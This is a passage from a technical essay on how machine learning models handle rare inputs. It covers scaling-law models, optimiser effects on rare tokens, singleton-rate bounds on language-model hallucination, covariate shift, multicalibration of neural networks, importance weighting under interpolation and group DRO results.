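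With a hundred million examples, the error falls to 0.007%, and most of it comes from items with a probability below one in a hundred million. An item of any fixed probability will almost certainly appear in training eventually, but by then most of the error comes from rarer items. As training proceeds in this model, the remaining excess loss shifts to ever rarer regions, each with less effect on the average loss.

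Whether the total is noticeable depends on α. If the learner made the two-context example's mistake on every item still unseen after a million examples, then for α = 1 this would add only 0.0012 nats to the loss, less than 1% of Chinchilla's estimated excess. For α = 0.1, about a third of inputs would still be unseen, and the same mistake would add more than half a nat. Halving the error would also take about 2,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for α = 1.

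Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. Its main defect here is that the learner never generalises. Someone who knows how English forms the past tense does not need to see every verb in it. If data follow such rules, learning depends on how often the sample illustrates each rule, and a rule can be common even if most of the sentences that use it are unique. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's items with data generated by a hierarchy of production rules. A network that can infer those rules has an S-shaped learning curve, in which the error falls steeply once the sample is large enough for the network to infer them.

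### Skills instead of items

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced Hutter's items with skills. They proposed that what a network learns consists of discrete pieces called *quanta*, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers. The network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th quantum helps on a fraction of inputs proportional to k^−(α+1), a network with the first n quanta has an excess loss proportional to n^−α.

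The two familiar kinds of scaling law then follow. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the excess falls with network size with exponent α. If the network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, the excess falls with dataset size with exponent α/(α+1), the same as Hutter's.

To test whether the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to report whether a particular set of three bits, out of a hundred, contained an odd number of ones. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask made up about 35% of the data and the rarest about one example in 17,000. The average loss fell along a smooth power law, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The networks mastered the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Partway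 through training, a network was therefore nearly perfect on some subtasks and at chance on others, and it was impossible to tell which from the average loss alone.

Real language models fit this picture less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about ten million tokens for the Pythia models, a public series of increasing size. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats) contributed most to the average. This fits the idea that a minority of inputs accounts for most of the remaining loss. But these are total losses, and a token can have a high loss because it is inherently unpredictable. The losses also did not split into learned and unlearned groups, and on most tokens the improvement came over several increases in model size instead of one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions use many quanta at once.

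The quantization model's exponents don't fully match published results either. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues shows a similar discrepancy: from its parameter exponent of 0.348, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted one is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes a "Domino" model, in which the network starts on one skill after finishing another. This model predicts equal exponents, which is closer to the published results. If skill frequency is exactly proportional to 1/rank, as word frequency roughly is, both models wrongly predict no improvement with size.

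In June 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues published a much larger test, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained more than 110 language models with up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens of mixed Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in context and fitted an S-shaped step to each token's loss curve. The steps had similar shapes, so how fast the average loss fell depended mainly on how many tokens were at their step at a given time. When they repeated a run with a different random seed, the loss on the same token fell at about the same point in training. The order of learning therefore seems to depend mostly on the data.

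Wang and colleagues also sorted the tokens by frequency. On average, the models learned rare tokens substantially later than common ones, with only small exceptions. They learned code later than general text, and tokens that require a long context later than those that can be predicted from a few preceding words. Hutter's model would predict this, but the frequency of a token only roughly approximates the probability of a region. The last part of an unusual name can be a rare token and still be easy to predict from the first part, while a common word can be hard to predict in an unusual argument.

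The sudden steps are less certain than the order. Wang and colleagues assumed one dominant step per token when they fitted the curves. Michaud and colleagues did not assume this, and they saw several smaller improvements on most tokens. A close match to the average loss cannot show which is right, because many small steps can add up to the same smooth curve as a few large ones.

Some independent evidence supports a minimum number of examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues of two language models, OLMo and GPT-J. In both, a simple linear representation of a factual relation formed only if its subjects and objects had occurred together often enough in the training text.

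### Optimisers and other training choices

Frequency affects how fast a model learns as well as what is in the sample. In the table of log-odds discussed earlier, plain gradient descent took millions of steps to correct the rare entry. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found the same problem in real networks. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens into groups by frequency, each with about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, made progress on every group.

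Kunstner and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model that behaves much like that table. Gradient descent is slow on rare classes because their gradients are small, and a step size large enough to make up for this would make training unstable on the common ones. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A class's low frequency shrinks both the gradient and the divisor by the same factor, so it has little effect on the step.

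Kunstner and colleagues then produced the effect in a task where it normally doesn't occur. MNIST has ten classes of handwritten digits, and gradient descent and Adam can both fit it perfectly. They kept about 5,000 images of each digit and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, marked by a barcode in the corner. Each new class made up about one image in 20,000, but together they were half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam improved on both halves. Both methods used the whole dataset at every step, so small batches that missed the rare classes cannot have caused the difference.

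The paper doesn't claim that imbalance is the only reason why Adam does better. Imbalance also doesn't always slow gradient descent, which fits rare classes quickly if the examples are so different that the network can learn each one separately. The experiments also measured training loss. Adam helps with rare classes that are in the sample, but no optimiser can learn from the label of an example that is missing from it. In ordinary training with small batches, most steps also make no correction to an entry that only a one-in-a-million context uses.

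Other choices besides the optimiser also divide the loss unevenly. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) varied the size of the vocabulary, the list of tokens used to split up a model's text. With a larger vocabulary, the loss fell on the 2,500 most common words and rose on the 20,000 rarest, but the average still fell because the common words dominate it. This happened in models with 85 million and 450 million parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites a 2024 finding by Pinto and colleagues that *weight decay*, a routine setting that shrinks the parameters slightly during training, disproportionately harmed rare tokens without this showing in the average training loss. In both cases, someone who tuned the setting by average loss alone could make the model worse on rare words without noticing.

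### Facts seen once and false statements

The missing mass also underlies a well-known argument about why language models state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala made it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They define the *singleton rate* as the number of questions that have an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. For instance, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pre-training to give wrong birthdays at least 20% of the time.

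The Good–Turing estimate makes the singleton rate roughly the probability that the next question with an answer is one the training data never answered. The model can't infer a birthday from a pattern, so if it names a date for such a question, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid these errors by always admitting ignorance, but it learns from text in which people mostly state the date. If it states dates as often as they do, it has to guess.

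The formal condition is a weak form of calibration, which requires the total probability that the model gives to its more likely answers to match the frequency of those answers in the true distribution. If the two differ, multiplying the probabilities of all those answers by a common factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to one, would lower the log loss. A model that is at a local minimum of the loss and flexible enough to make this change must therefore be calibrated in this sense, and this good fit is a reason to expect errors on unseen facts.

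This is consistent with the exact optimum being unique. Kalai and colleagues assume that the true distribution contains no false statements, so a model that matched it exactly would never generate one. But that model would have to encode every birthday, and no algorithm can learn a random date from a sample that does not contain it.

Their theorem also subtracts three correction terms from the singleton rate: the calibration error, 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to a question (about 0.005 for birthdays), and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. So the often-quoted 20% is the limit for very large samples. Kalai and colleagues also show that the guarantee is nearly the best possible, by describing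 a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

The errors fall on facts that are absent from the sample. The facts seen once are used only to help count the absent ones. According to Vitaly Feldman's theory of memorisation, a model may need to memorise facts it saw once when the data are long-tailed. Even if it memorised all of them, it could still make errors at this rate.

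The theorem depends on the facts being arbitrary. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is drawn uniformly at random, independently of the others, and can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if facts can be worded in several ways or if the training text contains mistakes. But many facts are partly predictable, which tends to reduce errors. A surname is some evidence of where a person was born, so a model can do better than chance even if it has never seen that person's birthplace.

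*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the 2023 version. That version requires all unseen statements to be about equally likely to be true or, in a weaker form, each probability to be within some factor of the average. It also requires far more unseen plausible statements than training examples. The error term in the bound grows with the size of the corpus, so the bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus. A further assumption about the probabilities of the facts removes the dependence on corpus size.

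The argument also applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood, but it would be a poor model of the training text. Post-training can move a language model toward this behavior, though they argue that most tests discourage it by giving no credit for admitting ignorance.

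*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experimental test. Miao and Kearns trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied how often the statements repeated. As the share of statements seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%, and miscalibration also rose. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows error rates below the singleton rate when a model is miscalibrated.

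Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned the language model T5-Small on invented biographies, and late in training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%, while the model's recall of facts on direct questions stayed about the same. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples late in training raised the rate of false statements, and repeating them early lowered it by only 8 to 10%.

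They also considered treating the bound as an equality to calculate a model's error rate from its singleton rate and miscalibration. This did not work because the coefficients varied too much with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Counting the facts seen once can suggest which kinds of fact a model will get wrong more often, but does not give a reliable error rate for a particular model.

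## How flexibility separates rare regions from common ones

The bound E/δ is tight only for a flexible model, and many models are not fully flexible. If a model uses the same parameters for common and rare inputs, fitting the common ones also changes its predictions on the rare ones. Whether those predictions improve depends on how well the model's assumptions match the truth.

### A line, a smooth curve and a table

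Suppose inputs range from 0 to 2. An input falls in the lower half with probability 0.999 and in the upper half with probability 0.001, and within each half all values are equally likely. The density, or probability per unit of length, is therefore about a thousand times lower in the upper half. Each outcome is a true value that depends on the input, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Three models are trained on the same million examples, of which about a thousand come from the upper half. The loss is squared error, so the excess loss in a region is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

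The first model is a table that divides the range into 200 intervals of width 0.01 and predicts the average outcome in each. A common interval contains about 10,000 examples, and averaging them reduces the noise to about 0.01. A rare interval contains about ten, which leaves an error of about 0.3, and the 999,000 common examples do not reduce it.

A straight line has only two parameters, and examples from the common half determine both almost completely. If the true function is also a straight line, the typical error is 0.0014 in the common half and 0.0037 in the rare half. The squared error is only about seven times as large in the rare half, because the only difference is that a slight error in the slope matters more with distance. The line would be almost as accurate in the rare half even if the sample contained no examples from it.

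Now suppose the true function is x²/4. The line that minimises the population loss is about 0.253x − 0.043, and more data will not improve it. Its typical error is 0.019 in the common half but 0.29 in the rare half, and at x = 2 it predicts 0.46 when the true value is 1.

The third model is a smooth curve, the best-fitting of all curves whose slope stays between −1 and 1. The table below gives its approximate errors, which are explained later.

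| Model | Typical error in the common half | Typical error in the rare half |
|---|---|---|
| Line, if the truth is a line | 0.0014 | 0.0037 |
| Line, if the truth is x²/4 | 0.019 | 0.29 |
| Smooth curve | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Table with 200 entries | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The loss alone barely distinguishes the first two rows. When the truth is curved, the line's population loss is about 1.0004, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor, and an estimate from a million new examples has a standard error of 0.0014. Fitting a parabola to the same data would easily reveal the curvature, but someone would have to suspect curvature to try it.

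### Covariate shift

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. Using a model only in a rare region is an extreme case. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) traces the basic theory to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. If the family of models is *well specified*, meaning that it contains the truth, the ordinary fit to the training data still converges to the right predictions on the shifted inputs.

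Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that, for log loss, the true parameters minimise the loss at every input separately, because the excess loss at any single input is a KL divergence. They therefore also minimise the average loss under any distribution of inputs, so a fit that converges to them on the training distribution is right on every other distribution too. This requires the training inputs to vary enough to determine the parameters. If every training input were 0.5, for example, the data would not determine the slope of a line.

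Shimodaira's result concerned very large samples. Ge and colleagues proved a version for finite ones, in which the excess loss on the new inputs is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here I_S and I_T are the *Fisher information* matrices for the training inputs and the new inputs. They measure how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Ge and colleagues also show that no other method can improve on the ordinary fit by more than a constant factor.

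For linear regression on d inputs that follow standard normal distributions, the trace is a² + σ²d when the new inputs are centred at distance a from the training mean with a standard deviation of σ. With one input and new values centred at 4.75 with a standard deviation of 1, the trace is about 23.6, compared with 1 for the original distribution. The training density at 4.75 is about 80,000 times lower than at the centre, but the excess loss is only about 24 times as large. When the linear model is correct, the error depends on how far away the new inputs are and not on their rarity as such.

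For a table, by contrast, the same formula gives a trace of 1/δ if all the new inputs fall in one entry of probability δ. That is a million for the rare context in the two-context example. The table is also well specified, since some setting of its entries is exactly right, and its rare entry converges to the truth, but only after many times 1/δ examples, as before. So even when the model family contains the truth, the common inputs still have to determine the parameters that matter for the rare ones.

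Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are often large enough to be approximately well-specified. I think this helps less with rare regions than it may seem to, because a family large enough to contain almost any truth usually also contains many models that match the truth on common inputs but not on rare ones. Their theorem rules out this problem by assuming that the training loss has a single minimum and that the training inputs provide information about every parameter. A network with more parameters than examples generally satisfies neither assumption.

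If the family does not contain the truth, the fit has to be wrong somewhere, and minimising the average loss puts the largest errors where few inputs fall, as happened with the line fitted to x²/4. The standard remedy is to weight the loss on each example by the ratio of the new input density to the training input density. Ge and colleagues show that in some misspecified cases the ordinary fit converges to the wrong parameters for the new inputs, while the weighted fit converges to the best available ones.

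In the example, weighting for the rare half swaps the line's two errors, giving 0.019 in the rare half and 0.29 in the common half. Only the thousand rare examples then count, so noise adds an error of about 0.045. If the truth were a straight line, the weighted fit would be about twelve times less accurate in the rare half than the unweighted fit. Weighting therefore helps only if the model is too rigid, and it has much less effect on networks that fit every training example exactly.

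### How many similar examples are enough

The commenter's argument needs "many training points similar to X", and a smooth curve in one dimension shows how many that is. Suppose we estimate the true value at x by averaging the outcomes of all examples within a distance h. If the slope of the truth never exceeds 1, examples in this window have true values within h of the one we want. With n examples and a density of p around x, the window contains roughly n × p × h examples, so the noise contributes a squared error of about 1/(nph). A wider window reduces the noise but includes less similar examples. The two errors balance when h² = 1/(nph), which gives

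h = (np)^(−1/3) and a squared error of about (np)^(−2/3).

A thousandfold drop in density therefore raises the smooth curve's squared error a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for the table. In the example above, the smooth curve's errors come from a window about 0.01 wide in the common half and 0.1 wide in the rare half.

*Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator* (Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov, 2022) calls np the local effective sample size. It studies the curve that minimises the squared training loss among all curves with a slope of at most 1, and proves that the curve's error follows this formula at every point simultaneously, with an extra factor of log n inside the cube root. It also proves that no method can do better in the worst case. Surprisingly, minimising a single average over all examples produces the right amount of smoothing in each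 region. Averaging over a window of fixed width does not, because a width that suits the common half is ten times too narrow for the rare half.

Their proof is a rigorous version of the commenter's argument. They assume that the fitted curve is too far from the truth at some point, then move it closer to the truth only near that point. They show that this lowers the training loss, which contradicts the assumption that the original curve minimised it. The hard part is constructing a replacement that also obeys the slope limit. The limit means the curve is not completely flexible, because changing it at one point can force changes nearby.

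The explicit formula also requires the density to stay above a minimum that depends on the sample size. Even for the smoothest densities in the theorem, this minimum is n^(−2/5) × log n, which is about 0.055 for a million examples. A density of 0.001 would need about a hundred billion examples, so the errors in the table above come from the rough argument, not the theorem. The proof also needs the exact minimiser of the training loss. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov leave open how close a curve's training loss must be to the minimum for the same result to hold.

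For the smooth curve, distance matters as well as probability. If neither the fitted curve nor the truth is ever steeper than 1, the gap between them grows by at most 2 per unit of distance from a point where they agree. A region within 0.01 of such a point therefore cannot have an error above 0.02, even if its probability is 10⁻⁹ or zero. In a region of the same probability at a distance of 1, the error could be as large as 2.

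Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov use the example of a hospital that learns how patients respond to a drug, and a second hospital that uses the predictions for different patients. If age is the only input and the first hospital happened to have no patients aged 63, its data on those aged 62 and 64 would probably be good enough. If it treated only adults, its data would be little help in predicting a five-year-old's response. Similarly, in the theory, if the density falls to zero at a single point, in proportion to the distance from it, the error there still shrinks with the sample size n, roughly as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/3). But if the density is zero on a whole interval, the error on that interval never disappears, however large the sample.

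This is harder to apply to real networks. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov show that their results hold for networks with one hidden layer of at least n − 1 units, but only for a single input variable and with the slope limit imposed during training. For d input variables, they conjecture a similar formula if the true function is smooth enough, which roughly means it has more than d/2 derivatives. That is a strong assumption when the input is a photograph with thousands of pixels. Ordinary training doesn't impose a slope limit either. The altered photographs that fool classifiers are very close to ordinary ones, pixel by pixel, so a classifier's output must change very steeply in some directions.

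### Groups that a small network can recognise

A neural network is much more flexible than a line, but unlike a lookup table, it doesn't have a separate entry for every input. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a low loss constrains such a network on many groups of inputs at once, even if its predictions are far from the truth overall.

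Their result concerns models that predict the probability f(x) that a label y is 1 rather than 0. Such a model is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated within every group in some large collection, and not only overall. Formally, the collection consists of functions c, called *auditors*, that take the input and the model's prediction and return a number between −1 and 1. The model is multicalibrated up to an error γ if

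| E[ c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x)) ] | ≤ γ

for every auditor, where E is the average over the whole distribution. An auditor that returns 1 inside a group and 0 outside it tests whether the average prediction in the group matches the average label. An auditor can also pick out only those members of the group to whom the model gives a probability near 0.7.

In the theorem, the auditors are all the functions that a network with k nodes can compute, and the model is a larger network with n nodes. If the model's squared population loss is within ε of the lowest that any n-node network can reach, then for any α > 0, the model is multicalibrated up to an error of √(α + ε) for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n. The theorem requires no assumption about the distribution, and it holds even if the best n-node network approximates the truth poorly. Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to log loss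 and other proper losses.

The proof starts from a model that fails the test for some auditor, so the average above equals some β with |β| > γ. Adding β × c(x, f(x)) to the model's predictions and clipping the results to between 0 and 1 lowers the squared loss by at least β². A network with n + k + 2 nodes can contain both the model and the auditor, so it can compute the corrected predictions. The model's loss is therefore at least β² above the best loss for networks of that size. But the best loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so k + 2 extra nodes can lower it by more than α at only a few sizes. At any other size, β² is at most α + ε.

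For a group of probability δ in which the average prediction is off by b, β equals δ × b, so the theorem limits b to at most √(α + ε)/δ. If α + ε is 10⁻⁴, the limit is 0.1 when δ is 0.1. When δ is 0.01, the limit is 1, which b cannot exceed anyway.

We can improve on this when the auditor simply marks a group. Adding the whole of b to the predictions in the group, instead of only δ × b, lowers the loss by δ × b². The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

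b² ≤ (α + ε) / δ.

This limit has the same form as E/δ, but α + ε replaces the total excess loss E. α + ε measures how much the model could gain from a few more nodes and better training, and it can be far smaller than E if the whole family of networks is far from the truth. The new limit is 0.03 for a region with a tenth of the probability and 0.1 for one with a hundredth, but it still excludes nothing for a region with one ten-thousandth.

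In the two-context example, the prediction in the rare context is off by 0.8, and correcting it would lower the squared loss by 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem can rule out this error only if α + ε is smaller than that. For auditors with ten nodes, it would then allow about 19 million unlucky network sizes. The rare context is very easy to recognise because the input shows it directly, but it is too improbable for the guarantee to be useful.

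The guarantee also does not cover a group that no small network can recognise from the input and the prediction. For a group that a small network can recognise, the guarantee covers only averages. The predictions may be too high for half of the group and too low for the rest, unless a small network can also tell the halves apart. Rigid models lack even this guarantee. The best logistic regression, for example, may be miscalibrated on the distribution as a whole.

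Błasiok and colleagues do not claim that training finds such networks. They assume unlimited data and computation, though they suggest that training with a single pass through the data, as is common for language models, comes closer to minimising the population loss. They also warn against concluding that optimising a network automatically makes it fair, partly because the protection gets weaker for smaller groups.

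### Tests on trained models

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets of tables, images and text, using ten models that ranged from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. They compared ordinary training with methods that find and correct miscalibrated groups after training. A typical group was people over 40 with a college education. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within the groups too.

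The correction methods need examples that the model has not trained on, so they leave less data for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Hansen et al., 2026) reports that for some tasks and groups, ordinary calibration methods gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a special correction. These results fit the theorem, but they don't tell us much about very rare groups, because measuring calibration within a group requires a reasonable number of labelled examples from it.

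Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, applied similar reasoning to language models. They asked a model the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. As in Kalai and colleagues' argument, a model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70% could lower its loss, here by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is available. They then assume that pre-training finds the improvements that are easy for the model to learn.

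In tests of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, models that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke this calibration, and so did letting a model reason step by step before answering. The theory predicts both exceptions, since reinforcement learning changes the training objective and step-by-step reasoning makes it hard for the model to predict in advance which answer it will reach.

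In a footnote, Nakkiran and colleagues note that a low loss over all the pre-training text is not quite enough for their argument. The model also has to be near a local optimum on each set of questions separately. They consider this plausible if the set resembles a reasonably large part of the pre-training text, but a set from a rare region does not.

Languages are a good test because a small network can easily recognise most of them and the amount of text varies greatly between them. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared eight families of language models in over 100 languages and found that calibration differed systematically between English and the rest. Models centred on English, such as LLaMA3, were well calibrated only in English. But Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English, so the amount of text cannot be the only cause.

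## Overfitting: rare training examples that are fitted exactly

Overfitting, which the commenter named as a complication, reverses part of the argument. A rare input has little weight in an average loss, but a large network can *interpolate* its training data, fitting every example exactly, including the noise. It then fits rare examples as closely as common ones.

If the average training loss over n examples is L, the loss on any one example is at most n × L, because no example has a negative loss. This is the bound E/δ again, with a single example in place of the rare region. With a million examples, a training loss of 0.01 nats guarantees almost nothing about any one of them. But a flexible network can be trained to a loss of 10⁻⁹ nats, and then no example can have a loss above 0.001 nats, so the network must give every recorded label a probability of at least 0.999, however rare the input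 is. No realistic training brings the excess population loss that low, so the same reasoning gives no useful bound on the loss for inputs outside the sample.

### One wrong label in the rare context

In the two-context example, suppose the true probability of "yes" is 1 in the common context and 0.9 in the rare one. A sample of a million examples contains one from the rare context, which an annotator mistakenly labelled "no" when the right answer was "yes". The model is a table with one entry per context. Once its training loss falls to 10⁻⁹ nats, it gives "yes" a probability of at most 0.001 in the rare context, so its excess loss there is at least 5.89 nats. At a training loss of 10⁻¹² nats, the excess is at least 12.1 nats. Better optimisation therefore makes the rare prediction worse. A table that ignored the rare example and kept an initial answer of 0.5 would have an excess of 0.37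 nats there.

Suppose a larger sample contains ten rare questions, all worded differently, with nine answers of "yes" and one mistaken "no". The table would answer 0.9, which happens to be exactly right, but it would not fit the ten answers exactly. A network that can tell the wordings apart can fit all ten. It could answer "no" only to the exact wording of the mislabelled question. It could copy the answer of the most similar training question, and so answer "no" to perhaps a tenth of new questions. Or it could answer "no" to every new question in the context and treat the nine correct examples as exceptions. All three have a training loss of zero, so which one training produces depends only on the inductive bias.

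### Why weights stop mattering

Giving rare inputs more weight in the loss, known as *importance weighting*, made the line fitted to x²/4 more accurate in the rare half because a rigid model has to make errors somewhere. If a model can interpolate the training data, the weights don't change which fits are optimal, because a sum of losses with positive weights is zero only if every loss is zero.

Log loss never reaches zero, so the importance weights might still affect how a network approaches it. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights had no discernible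 effect.

The networks also agreed on individual pictures. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The two figures are not quite comparable, because each of the 17 models' labels was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random variation.

Two training examples on a line are enough to show the mechanism. One belongs to the common class and lies at +1, and the other belongs to the rare class and lies at −1. The model gives an input x the score R(x − b), where b is the boundary between the classes and R is the steepness of the score. For a well-classified example, the log loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is the size of the score. If the rare example has weight w, the total loss is about

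e^(−R(1 − b)) + w × e^(−R(1 + b)),

and for a given R the best boundary is

b = ln w / (2R).

With w = 256, the boundary is at 0.28 when R is 10 and at 0.028 when R is 100. Training can always lower the loss by increasing R, because both examples are already on the correct side. The boundary therefore moves back toward zero, where it would be without any weights.

With many examples and many dimensions, a linear model trained this way approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. This happens whenever the data are *separable*, meaning that some linear boundary classifies them all correctly. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple explanation for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 5 is the same as including it five times, and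 copies do not change where the nearest examples are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect.

The drift can be slow. In the two-point example, each step of gradient descent increases R by an amount roughly proportional to e^(−R), so R grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and halving the shift requires squaring the number of steps. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but the most heavily weighted versions needed over a hundred to settle, so weights can still matter in a short training run.

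Byrd and Lipton tested whether the weights had little effect only because the right label for a cat or dog does not depend on how often each animal appears. They flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, so that the classes overlapped. The network could still separate the finite sample, and the weights still had little effect. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, which fits the formula because the penalty keeps R finite. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the penalty, because how much the weights matter then depends on a setting that people choose for other reasons.

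### Other losses and other weighting schemes

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential shape of the log loss, not the size of the network. They replaced the log loss with one that falls as a power of the margin m for well-classified examples. If the loss is 1/m, the total in the two-point example is 1/(R(1 − b)) + w/(R(1 + b)). R is a common factor, so it no longer affects the best boundary, which is at (√w − 1)/(√w + 1). For w = 256 that is 0.88, however long training continues.

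They also proved that the new loss can reduce error on unseen data. In their theorem, a linear model learns two clusters of points in a very high-dimensional space, one with τ times as many training examples as the other. Under suitable conditions, the error falls to zero as the sample grows if the weights are close to τ³ (the usual weight is τ). If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least an eighth of the time.

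The gains were smaller with real networks. On 5,000 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, the weighted log loss gave a test accuracy of 57.8%, and the new loss gave 60.4% with the usual weights and 63.0% with stronger ones. Unweighted log loss reached 60.5%, so the usual weights brought no improvement with either loss. Wang and colleagues also trained on 2% of CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, in which one of four groups had only 33 examples. Accuracy on the worst group was 43.1% with weighted log loss and 53.3% with the new loss. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1%, although with a standard error of 8.6 points.

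*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the unweighted average loss.) Its first case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared error. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one parameter setting reachable from a given starting point fits every example, so all weighting schemes that reach zero training loss from that point end at the same model. Squared error has no exponential tail, so the shape of the log loss cannot fully explain the negative result.

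For sufficiently wide networks, weighted and ordinary training on squared error provably lead to nearly the same predictions at every input in a bounded region, including inputs far from the training data. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by an amount of order √ε.

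These theorems apply to training that continues indefinitely on networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models, so real networks may behave differently. Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data, starting from a better pre-trained model, or changing the loss so that small groups get larger margins.

### Training for the worst group

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that holds for most training examples but has no real connection to the label. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well on average by looking at the background, but this shortcut fails in the rare region of waterbirds on land. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on such a pattern can lower the loss on new data from the training distribution.

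Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a training method called *group DRO*, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. They used three datasets:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures, of which 56 show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs labelled by hair colour, of which 1,387 show blond men.
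- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second. In 1,521 of them it does, even though the second contains a negation.

The smallest groups therefore make up about 1% of the data, a far larger share than the rare context. With standard settings, ordinary training fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

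| Dataset | Ordinary, standard settings | Group DRO, standard settings | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

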